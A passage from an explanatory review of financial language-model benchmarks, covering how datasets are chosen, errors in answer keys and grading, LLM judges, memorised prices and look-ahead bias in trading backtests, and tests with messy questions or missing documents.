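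To choose among the existing datasets, Peng and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on each one. They called a dataset easy if the average was above 60%, hard if below 20%, and medium otherwise. Among similar datasets of the same difficulty, they kept the one on which the two models differed most. Of the 21 models they then tested, GPT-4o came first with 46.01% overall, but it scored only 9.79% and 5.31% on the two sets of mixed-language questions.

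These low scores are easy to misread because MultiFinBen grades the mixed-language questions with ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "Revenue rose 8% because cloud sales grew". An answer that changes "rose" to "fell" shares six of the seven words and scores 0.86. A correct answer such as "Higher demand for cloud services lifted turnover by 8%" shares only "cloud" and "8%", and scores 0.25. A model can also lose points by giving a longer answer than the expert did.

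The method for choosing datasets has a related flaw, because it can't distinguish a hard question from an awkward format. MultiFinBen classes FinQA as hard because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 averaged under 20% on it. But a system built in 2021 got 65%, and GPT-4 got 63% in the earlier paper. The summary task that asks for ones and zeros is also classed as hard. Peng and colleagues also report that scores drop from 32.73% on easy tasks to 7.20% on hard ones. These figures are probably averages over all 21 models, including those that can't process images or sound, because a task is classed as easy only if GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 averaged more than 60% on it.

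Other suites cover Chinese. In *Golden Touchstone*, Wu, Liu and colleagues test eight tasks in Chinese and English, and criticise earlier suites for low-quality datasets. In *FLAME*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected about 16,000 questions in Chinese from 14 professional certifications, including those for accountants, investment analysts and risk managers. Exam questions have clearer answers than most of FinBen's tasks, and people already use the same exams to judge human candidates, though those candidates also need supervised experience before they can manage a client's money.

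An unrelated benchmark from 2026 is also called FLAME. Islam and colleagues at the Vector Institute, who are not the FinanceBench team, generate its questions from two textbooks, one on corporate finance and one on personal finance. They treat each chapter as a separate skill and score it separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro works out a chain of steps based on the chapter, then writes a question that requires those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the reasoning and the answer. The team left out easy and medium questions because nearly every model could answer them.

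A finance doctoral student spent 60 hours checking about 150 of the questions and found no wrong answers in the random samples. Tests of 12 models showed differences by skill that earlier benchmarks had missed. A bank choosing a model for pension questions could look only at the scores for the relevant chapters. One weakness is that two of the tested models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also helped check the questions. Questions they couldn't solve or verify were probably less likely to pass the checks, which may have inflated their scores.

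### What an average conceals

The results of FinBen's dozens of tasks are hard to combine into one number because they use different scales. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on stock direction but a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0. One sentiment task measures the size of the error, so lower is better, and one measure of summary quality is always negative in the results. MultiFinBen's tasks use accuracy, word overlap, correlation, transcription errors and a ratio of trading returns to risk, so its overall score of 46.01% doesn't mean "right 46% of the time".

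The choice of measure can change how well a model appears to perform. InternLM's average F1 on the nine risk datasets is 0.74, which looks decent, but its average MCC is 0.003, which is no better than guessing.

An overall score also depends on how the results are weighted. If every test case in the June 2024 version counts equally, risk management makes up a third of the total, and one dataset of sentences about causes counts for almost twice as much as all four question-answering datasets together. If every dataset counts equally, that same dataset counts only as much as one with 97 cases. Neither weighting reflects how often people need these tasks or how serious a mistake would be.

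The FinBen task closest to a question a saver might ask is probably a set of 228 Spanish exam questions for financial planners. In 2024, GPT-4 answered 34% of them correctly, and the best model, Mixtral, answered 38%. If the score were averaged over all the test cases in FinBen's final version, these questions would make up about a third of one percent of it.

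## Errors in answer keys and in grading

A faulty answer key or scoring rule can make a model's benchmark score too low or too high. This probably happened in parts of FinBen, such as the summary task on which every model scored zero. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more directly in *FinanceReasoning* by correcting four public datasets and comparing models' scores on the old and new versions.

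### Rechecking four datasets

Each question in these datasets has a numerical answer and a short program that calculates it. CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA. FinCode and FinanceMath need more financial knowledge, for example about bond yields. The reviewers were eight graduate students with backgrounds in finance and computer science, and two Chartered Financial Analysts. Two students checked each question, and the analysts settled any disagreements.

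| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | Share changed | DeepSeek-R1, old version | DeepSeek-R1, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.2% | 60.9% | 87.4% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.7% | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.9% | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.0% | 71.0% | 83.5% |

About 7% of the 1,330 questions had a wrong answer in the key, and another 8% were unclear or impossible to answer. One unclear question asked for the change in a company's total cost of revenue between two years. The cost fell by 3,015, or 5.81%, but only the percentage counted as correct.

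A question in FinCode shows what a wrong key looks like. An investor buys a five-year bond with a 6% annual coupon for 89.4535 and sells it after four years. Interest rates move to 8.5% just after the purchase. What yield does the investor earn? The original key was 3.77%. That can't be right, because the coupon alone pays 6 a year on a price of about 89, or 6.7%, and the bond also rises in value. The corrected solution has two parts:

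**four coupons of 6, reinvested at 8.5%: 6 × (1 + 1.085 + 1.085² + 1.085³) = 27.24**

**sale price with one year left: 106 / 1.085 = 97.70**

The investor ends up with 124.93, so the annual return is (124.93 / 89.4535)^(1/4) − 1, or 8.71%. Under the old key, a model that calculated this correctly got no credit.

### Separating the key from the scoring rule

DeepSeek-R1's score on CodeFinQA rose by 26.5 points, from 484 correct answers to 695, after Tang and colleagues changed both the questions and the scoring rule. The new questions specify the unit, the sign and the number of decimal places. The new rule accepts answers within 0.2% of the key, down from 1%. They didn't test the old questions under the new rule, or the new questions under the old one, so we can only put limits on the effect of each change.

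The team corrected or clarified 113 questions in CodeFinQA. If the model got all of them wrong before the changes and right afterwards, they would explain 113 of the 211 extra correct answers, or 14.2 points. At least 98 of the extra correct answers, or 12.3 points, must therefore come from questions that the team did not count as changed. Corrected answer keys alone can explain at most 6.9 points.

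The narrower margin can't explain these improvements, because it can only turn right answers into wrong ones. The most likely cause is the new formatting instructions, such as "Answer as a percentage to three decimal places". Without them, a model can be marked wrong for writing a percentage as a decimal, as may have happened on FinQA in FinBen. Differences between runs or in how software extracted the final number may also have contributed. So a large part of the improvement probably came from telling the model how to write its answer.

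On FinanceMath, the revised questions and the new grading rule seem to have had opposite effects on scores. The old rule ignored units and signs, so the new one was stricter. The score of DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's extra reasoning training, rose only from 58.5% to 59.5%, although the team had changed 30% of the questions. A score that hardly moves after a revision is therefore weak evidence that the old answer key was sound.

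The revision also reversed the two models' order on CodeFinQA, where V3 went from seven questions ahead of R1 to 16 behind. Tang and colleagues interpret this as showing R1's real advantage. But a lead of 16 could be due to chance if one model was right and the other wrong on more than about 66 of the 795 questions. The evidence from FinanceMath is much stronger, since R1's lead there grew from 12.5 to 24 points.

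The new version has its own flaws. One CodeFinQA question originally asked about debt due in 2006, which the company's table doesn't include. The revised question asks for the value of debt due in 2011 "as of December 31, 2011", but the table gives the position at the end of 2006. It also asks for this value as a percentage, and a reader would have to guess that this means a percentage of all the debt in the table, which gives the key's answer of 9.562.

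### Other checks of answer keys

Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, reviewed 100 wrong answers from a system that scored 75.3% on FinQA. They traced seven to a wrong answer key or an unclear question, nine to failed retrieval and the rest to the system's reasoning. The system got about 283 of the 1,147 test questions wrong, so 7% of its errors is about 20 questions. Correcting those keys and questions would raise its score by less than two percentage points.

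This is well below the level in CodeFinQA. At that rate, about 80 of the keys in FinQA's test set would be wrong. Converting FinQA into CodeFinQA may explain some of the gap. The system may also have learned patterns in the key, because it chose its worked examples by whether they led to answers that matched the key. The reviewers also graded the system strictly. One question asked for the variation in lease payments, which fell from $148 million to $124 million. The system answered −24 and the key was 24. Khatuya and colleagues counted this as a reasoning error, although both answers are defensible.

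Newer benchmarks show how much checking an answer key needs. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), reviewers threw out 159 of 759 draft questions and revised 494 of the remaining 600. Most of the revisions only fixed references to the evidence, but 80 corrected the calculation. A finished key can have far fewer errors. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), two experts checked about a tenth of a test on extracting facts from financial documents. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another, which changed models' scores on the checked items by at most 1.4 points.

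### How well people do

Keys contain errors partly because the questions are hard for people too. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) uses a benchmark of 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. People answered 82.8% of such questions correctly and completely, and made claims that the report didn't support at a rate of 2.8%. They worked full time for several weeks, had no deadline, and were told to double-check every answer, so Spörer regards the result as an upper limit for analysts in a hurry.

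Questions about a company's business segments caused the most trouble. Companies often break down their business in several ways, such as by product and by region, and people missed some of these breakdowns. They also mistook one division's figures for the whole company's. Cash flow tables often ran over several pages, and a keyword search found part of the table without the header on an earlier page. When asked for the "key" financial figures, people often went straight to the main statements and missed the summary page, where the company lists the measures it considers most important.

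Over all the questions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would score about 74%, below the human result. Its score of 88.4% is above the human result but excludes 575 questions for which the search software failed to find enough of the relevant text. The model got only 12% to 13% of those right. The people had to search for themselves. The software's search was deliberately simple, so a better one would probably narrow or close the gap.

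Spörer also used models to find mistakes in the key, by reviewing every answer that the LLM judge marked wrong in a trial run. The review led to corrections of 67 incomplete answers and 15 with unsupported claims. The method is efficient, but it misses any mistake that the models share with the key, and it moves the key closer to the models' own answers.

At least one answer in the key remains doubtful. Asked for Unilever's business segments in 2021, most models confused its three reporting segments, such as Home Care, with five areas it had picked for growth, such as prestige beauty. The key lists the five growth areas, and only two of 20 models got credit. Spörer treats this as a failure of comprehension, but the key's answer is probably the weaker one, because an accountant asked for a company's segments would normally name the ones it uses in its accounts.

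### Three answers to one ratio

Even a correct key can lead to unfair grades if a question has more than one reasonable answer, as some FinanceBench questions do. For example, a hypothetical company makes a profit of $120 million, and its equity (what it owns minus what it owes) rises from $900 million to $1,100 million over the year. In the key, its return on equity is profit divided by year-end equity, or 10.91%. Many analysts would instead divide by the average equity for the year, $1,000 million, and get 12.0%.

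The table shows how different scoring rules would grade three defensible answers and one mistake. Each percentage at the top is the largest allowed difference from the answer in the key, as a share of that answer.

| Answer | How the model got it | Exact match | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | Year-end equity, one decimal place | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
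| 11% | Year-end equity, no decimals | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Probably right |
| 12.0% | Average equity | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on instructions |
| 10.45% | Last year's profit of $115 million, by mistake | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Probably wrong |

No tolerance band grades all four correctly, because any band wide enough to accept 12.0% would also accept the mistake, which is closer to the key. An LLM judge could do better if it were given the model's working and told to accept other standard definitions. A judge given only the key and the final number has no good basis for accepting 12.0%.

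Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) chose the 5% band for *FINCHAIN*, a benchmark of financial calculations, noting that auditors usually ignore errors below 5% of a base figure such as earnings. But that convention concerns whether an error would mislead readers of a whole set of accounts, and 5% can be a large error in a single figure. If the correct mortgage rate is 5%, an answer of 5.25% would pass, and on a $300,000 loan the difference is about $750 in interest in the first year.

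The simplest remedy is to put the definition and the number of decimals in the question, as Tang and colleagues did. This makes grading fairer but the test easier than real work, because someone who asks a chatbot for a company's return on equity rarely says which equity figure to use. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only cases where the model has all the information it needs.

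### LLM judges and finance experts

Longer answers need a judge, and LLM judges often agree with each other. When Spörer had other models regrade 100 answers, their grades matched the original ones 89% to 94% of the time. But LLM judges may make the same mistakes, so comparing their grades with experts' grades is more informative.

Judges do fairly well at choosing the better of two answers. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience preferred the same piece of personalised advice as the judge 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research reports, found that judges and experts agreed in 72.9% of such comparisons. The experts agreed with each other even less often, so some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task rather than bad judging. However, the *ICBCBench* result comes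 from only 15 samples, and the judges' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 12.2 points.

Grading a single answer seems to be harder. For *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels matched the person's on 69% of the answers, and on about 84% when "incomplete" was counted as correct. About half of the disagreements were therefore over whether an answer was complete.

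A detailed rubric helps a lot. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on large spreadsheet models, such as the valuation of a company. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores when it used a finance professional's rubric, but only 0.20 when it used a rough guideline from someone without financial expertise.

Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge consistently overrated the models, even with the rubric. Experts gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8% on ten tasks, while the judge gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on the full set of 25. The task sets differ, so these figures don't measure the judge's error exactly. The judge may have overrated the models because many faults were hard to see, such as fixed numbers typed in where a formula belonged, or values invented to make a balance sheet balance. The judge, Claude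 Sonnet 4.6, also showed signs of favouring its own work, which it scored above that of Opus 4.6.

Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, compared a judge's grades for GPT-4o with those of human raters. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge rejected 10.8% that the raters accepted and accepted only 0.9% that they rejected. GPT-4o therefore scored 62.1% under the judge and 72.0% under the human raters. The judge tended to reject correct answers that were less specific than the key.

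An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge raises or lowers scores. For high-risk financial uses, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating judges against human-rated examples, with regular expert checks. Calibration would show the direction of the error as well as its size.

### Which score differences mean little

Suppose a model's true accuracy is *a*, the grader marks a share *m* of its right answers wrong, and it marks a share *p* of its wrong answers right. Then:

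**measured score = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × p**

In the legal study, *m* was 15% and *p* about 3%. If a grader makes these errors equally often for every model, the gap between any two models shrinks to 82% of its true size, but their order stays the same. A ten-point lead, for example, is measured as about eight points. Grading errors change a ranking only when they affect one model more than another, for example because it writes decimals where the key has percentages, or because the judge scores its own answers too highly.

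Errors in an answer key also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly, so a higher score near that limit can be a bad sign. If 7% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 93%. A model that scores 96% must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key or because it saw the key in training.

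How large a score difference must be to show that one model is better depends on how the flawed questions affect the models. If each model's result on them is like an independent coin toss, the 113 in the old CodeFinQA can easily produce a gap of almost two points between equally good models, and the 60 in FinanceMath can produce a gap of more than five. These gaps add to the usual uncertainty from a limited number of questions. But if most of the flawed questions depend on one convention, such as whether answers are percentages or decimals, a model that follows it could be marked correct on nearly all of them. In the worst case, the false gap approaches 14 points on CodeFinQA and 30 on FinanceMath.

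For long reports, the number of tasks matters most. If a judge's errors are independent and as large as in *ICBCBench*, a gap of eight points between two models on 25 reports could be noise. More reports would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't remove a consistent bias towards one model.

A practical check is to read the questions on which two models got different results. This requires access to the key, which outsiders don't always have. Tang and colleagues couldn't recheck the 1,000 questions in FinanceMath's main test set because the answers aren't public. Keeping answers private makes it harder for models to memorise them, but also harder to find mistakes in the key.

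## Memorised answers and trading tests on past data

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes benchmark questions and the figures needed to answer them. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in training data. For example, Microsoft's LinkedIn revenue for 2018 appears in both the company's filings and the published TAT-QA dataset, so a model could correctly answer 5,259 million without reading the table it is given. Its answer would be poor evidence that it can read a new table.

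Look-ahead bias is an error in tests on past data that occurs when the model already knows what happened next. It matters most in backtests, where researchers run a trading strategy on old prices and news to see what it would have earned. A model can gain from hindsight without recalling an exact price. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the article might call it optimistic, while one that has learned about the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Look-ahead bias is less of a concern when a model copies a number out of a document, because the right answer doesn't depend on later events.

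### Probes for memorised answers

The simplest test for memorised answers is to ask a model, without giving it reference material, about a date before its training cutoff, when its training data end. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the figure. For 1990 to September 2023, its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points, and it put the rate on the correct side of a threshold 99% of the time. For October 2023 to February 2025, the average error was 0.26 points and the threshold accuracy was 53%. The later period has only 17 months, so the margin of error on the 53% is about 24 points, but even the top of that range, about 77%, is far below 99%.

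Models also memorise share prices. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 averaged 93% on questions about how particular events had affected prices and 85% on questions about the prices themselves, where an answer within 1% earned full marks and one within 3% earned half. The researchers also deliberately produced memorisation by training two small models on stock data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on dates in that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

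Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't seem to work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and then asked whether US growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though that is probably only two out of five. They also prove that forecasts alone can't be used to distinguish skill from memory, because a correct forecast may be recalled and a wrong one may come from a model imitating what people believed at the time.

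Another way to test for memorisation is to alter the input. If a researcher changed LinkedIn's revenue in the table to 4,870 and the model still answered 5,259, the answer would have come from memory. Li, Zeng and colleagues tried this on five trading agents running on GPT-4o, at 30 dates for each of ten large US companies. They removed or changed news events, replaced prices with averages or random ones, and altered financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to memory. But an agent that ignored its input and said "buy" 80% of the time and "hold" otherwise would repeat its answer 68% of the time by chance. The agents clearly ignored much of their input, but a tendency to say "buy" could explain that as well as memory.

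Researchers also mask names and dates, with mixed success. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from executives' opening remarks on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and the exact quarter and year in 93% of Apple's. Masking worked much better in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading benchmark that replaces stock symbols and dates with aliases, including in the results of the agent's tools. Attempts to recover both the stock and the date succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, probably because a series of prices contains far fewer clues than an executive's remarks. Failed attempts don't prove that the masking is complete, though, because a model that can't name the stock may still recognise its industry or a famous crash.

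A model's memory of companies can also lower simulated returns. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin used GPT-3.5 to judge the tone of company headlines and simulated trades based on those judgements. Within the training period, the strategy earned more when they hid the companies' names, especially for large companies. They attribute this to a distraction effect, in which the model's knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of the headline. After the training cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

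The most direct check compares results before and after the model's training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran their five agents on Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021 and the last two of 2024. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. The agents still kept 28% to 50% of their earlier returns, although the paper's introduction describes a collapse to "a statistical zero". Look-ahead bias is a likely cause of the drop, but the test covers only one half-year on each side of the cutoff, so other differences between the two markets could explain some of it.

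A model's knowledge cutoff can be uncertain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses 2,226 dated facts to estimate each model's cutoff, then compares the estimate with the date the developer publishes and the date the model gives when asked. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests statistically whether a model's apparent skill depends on what it has memorised.

### FinBen's trading test

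The ten stocks in FinBen's trading test are Tesla, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Disney, General Motors, the Chinese carmaker Nio and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Xie and colleagues put each model inside FinMem, a trading agent that stores past news and its own earlier reflections. The model saw prices, news and sentiment data, and chose to buy, sell or hold. Besides returns, the test reports the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts them for risk:

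**Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns**

These are the averages over the ten stocks, with what the paper describes as 95% confidence intervals.

| Strategy | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.2% ± 25.3 | 1.51 ± 1.08 |
| Gemini | 15.0% ± 28.0 | 1.03 ± 1.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% ± 22.2 | 0.15 ± 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.0% ± 24.7 | 0.52 ± 1.48 |
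| Llama 3 70B | −2.6% ± 22.6 | −0.04 ± 1.19 |
| Buy and hold | −4.0% ± 22.4 | 0.02 ± 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.5% ± 19.1 | −0.19 ± 0.84 |

The intervals overlap widely, running from about 3% to 53% for GPT-4 and from −26% to 18% for buying and holding. The overlap doesn't settle the comparison, because both strategies traded the same stocks, and GPT-4 did better on all ten, by an average of 31 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of skill than the same result from ten independent tests would be, because the stocks all went through the same market in the same months, and about 70% of the total lead comes from Tesla, Nio and Coinbase.

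Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that FinBen describes a year of data, but the plotted trades run only from about October 2022 to April 2023. They also couldn't tell what the intervals measure. The published results for individual stocks don't clarify this, since GPT-4's average there is 26.8%, not 28.2%.

GPT-3.5's result on Tesla suggests that the comparison with buy-and-hold was uneven. The model gained 25.2137% while a buy-and-hold investor lost 25.2137%, with identical volatility, so it almost certainly bet against the stock throughout. Agents could therefore profit from falling prices, which a buy-and-hold investor can't do, and four of the ten stocks fell by 16% or more. The prompt also seems to contain a mistake, because it tells the model to be risk-seeking when its return is positive or zero, "but" also risk-seeking when its return is negative.

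It is hard to tell how much look-ahead bias contributed, because the paper lists the model only as GPT-4, and early versions had a training cutoff of September 2021, before the test began. GPT-4o's training data covered the whole period, and it did well on Li and Zeng's memory questions about those months, yet it lost money in this test. A model that can recall a price when asked doesn't necessarily use it when trading.

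Another test of the same agent casts more doubt on the ranking. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, ran FinMem with GPT-4o from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. It lost 20.1% trading Amazon shares, but gained 11.4% on them in FinBen. Buying and holding the shares lost 13% in one test and 16% in the other, so the test dates must be close. The 31-point gap between two runs of the same agent and model is as large as GPT-4's average lead over buying and holding.

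### Two decades instead of six months

Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a framework for testing trading strategies on past data from 2004 to 2024. Each year it draws stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later left the stock market. They tested two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, against simpler methods such as ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The table shows average results per stock under two ways of choosing stocks.

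| Strategy | Random stocks: yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

Both agents did worse than buying and holding on randomly chosen stocks. FinAgent earned the highest return on stocks that had recently done well but had a low Sharpe ratio, which the researchers blame on poor risk management. But its volatility was lower than that of buying and holding, so a few very large gains probably raised its average return while it did poorly on most stocks. In years when the market rose by 20% or more, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding.

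The models' training data covered much of this period. Li and Kim's team argue that any leakage would have helped the agents, so their failure counts even more against them. This is plausible but not certain, since Glasserman and Lin found a case where knowledge of companies lowered returns. The study also tests only two agents, both using older models and trading one stock at a time, so it is much stronger evidence against the earlier claims for those agents than against current models.

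### Survivors, periods and costs

Survivorship bias arises when a backtest leaves out companies that failed or left the market. Studies cited by Li, Kim and colleagues estimate the distortion at 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Picking famous stocks by hand can distort results far more. In FINSABER's long test, holding Tesla returned 38% a year and holding Netflix 24%, compared with 6.7% for random stocks. A researcher who chooses Tesla today already knows that it did well, even if the model has no information about its later performance. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) deals with both problems by using the index's actual members on each date and replacing their names with codes, though it doesn't claim that this stops all leakage.

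Researchers can also choose a favourable period or set-up. Xu and colleagues reviewed ten eligible papers, and eight had no continuous test lasting a full year. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most in the test itself. Suppose a team tries four prompts with each of three memory settings, and none of the 12 combinations has any real skill. If the results are independent and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

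The evidence doesn't support one claim about short test periods, though. Li, Kim and colleagues report that extending FinMem's test by two months turned a 23% gain on Microsoft into a 22% loss. That would require a fall of about 37% in those two months, but the largest fall reported for the entire longer test is 29%. The longer result comes from another team's paper, so that team's run must have differed in the first six months too. The comparison is further evidence of how much results vary between runs, but it doesn't show the effect of adding two months.

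Trading costs can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent and a buy-and-hold investor each start with $10,000. Before costs, the agent gains 12% in a year with 200 orders, each for the full amount, while the investor gains 8% with two orders. Both pay the broker's commission used in FINSABER, which is $0.0049 per share with a minimum of $0.99 per order. At $100 a share, the commission on 100 shares would be $0.49, so the minimum applies. Each order also loses 0.05% because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. One of the systems that Xu and colleagues reviewed deducts costs at the same rate.

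| | Agent | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before costs | $1,200 | $800 |
| Commission | $198 | $2 |
| Loss on prices | $1,000 | $10 |
| Gain after costs | $2 | $788 |

With a $1,000 account, the commission alone would take a fifth of the agent's money. Taxes and the costs of running the model and betting on falling prices would be extra. In a test of a system called TradingAgents on five stocks over a year, costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22, although Xu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the calculation from the published figures. None of the 18 trading studies in their review fully documented its costs, its stock selection or the model's possible exposure to the test period, though the returns themselves may be sound.

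### Newer and live tests

Researchers can reduce the problem of memorised answers by testing models on events after their training cutoff. *StockBench* (2025) does this with a main test from March to June 2025, and concludes that success on fixed financial questions doesn't necessarily carry over to trading. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) uses live data from US stocks and from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. *When Agents Trade* (2025) presents a live benchmark called Agent Market Arena and reports that the design of the agent affected results more than the choice of model.

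A model can't remember a price that doesn't exist yet, so live tests are the best protection against look-ahead bias. But they have to wait for the market. If returns are roughly independent from day to day, the 95% margin of error on a yearly Sharpe ratio is:

**about 2 / √(length of the test in years)**

Agent Market Arena's test covers two stocks and two cryptocurrencies over August and September 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. Over two months, the margin of error on a Sharpe ratio is nearly 5, while buying and holding in FINSABER's tests had ratios between 0.3 and 0.7. Distinguishing a ratio of 0.5 from zero would take about 16 years of data. Comparing two strategies on the same stocks can take less time, because some of the luck cancels out. But a live test can't include a market crash unless one happens, and nobody can rerun it with next year's model. Tests on live data can also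 have unrealistic trading costs. LiveTradeBench simulates its trades and leaves out fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

Questions whose answers are due on a known date can give test results sooner than trading. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests how well models estimate economic figures before their official release. A question stops being new once its answer is published, so researchers have to keep writing more, and models tested in different months face different questions. If researchers add only a few questions after each training cutoff, they may also miss a sizeable effect of memorisation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore advise against using a small sample from after the cutoff to confirm a result from before it.

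Private test sets, which some agent benchmarks use, let researchers reuse the same questions, but outsiders can't check the answer key. They don't prevent look-ahead bias if the questions concern past prices, because the model may have learned those prices elsewhere. Masking keeps long histories usable, but it also removes legitimate knowledge, such as which companies are banks. Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date so they can test them on older markets without hindsight. However, these models learn from less text, and their results may not apply to the models people use.

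## What happens when questions and documents are less tidy

A question about recent events avoids the problem of memorised answers, but it can still be much tidier than the questions people ask in practice. A standard test item usually guarantees that the question is clear, its premise is correct, the right document is present and readable, and an answer exists.

Researchers put a lot of work into making benchmark questions complete and answerable, which nobody does for the questions people type into a chatbot. For *XFINBENCH*, Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025) started with exercises from graduate finance textbooks and used GPT-4o to turn open-ended ones, such as one on the pros and cons of options and forward contracts, into questions with one clear answer. They then checked that each question contained all the necessary information and had a correct answer, and discarded about a third of them.

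### Misspelled questions and missing documents

FailSafeQA removes several of the guarantees one at a time. Kamble, Russak and colleagues at Writer, a company that develops language models, describe it in *Expect the Unexpected* (2025). They took 220 questions about 10-K filings and wrote three more versions of each: one with spelling mistakes, one shortened to a search query, and one in lay terms. The lay version of a question about the main reason for a revenue increase was "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" They also damaged the text of each filing the way a poor scan would, replaced the filing with an unrelated one, or left it out.

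An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptable. The robustness score is the share of questions for which a model gave acceptable answers to all five answerable versions: the original, the three rewordings and the bad scan. The context grounding score covers the cases with a wrong or missing document, where the model should decline and explain why. The table shows the share of acceptable responses for six of the 24 models.

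| Model | Original | Misspelled | Shortened | Lay terms | Bad scan | All five (robustness) | Wrong document | No document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 95% | 95% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 81% | 66% |
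| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 89% | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 80% | 51% | 22% |

Rewording a question did little harm. The largest drop for any of the 24 models was nine points. Bad scans lowered some small models' scores by up to 17 points but made no difference to GPT-4o. Models did much worse when they should have declined to answer. With a wrong or missing document, o3-mini failed 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 63%. Requests for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, were especially risky, and o3-mini properly declined only 27% of them, compared with 63% of plain questions.

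Kamble and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness (R) and context grounding (G), and combine the two in a compliance score that gives more weight to declining:

**compliance = 1.25 × R × G / (0.25 × G + R)**

Writer's own financial model, Palmyra-Fin, comes first with 0.81, just ahead of Qwen2.5-32B with 0.80. But the results don't show a general trade-off between handling messy questions and declining to answer. Across the 24 models, the two scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.4, so models that did better on one were, if anything, slightly better on the other.

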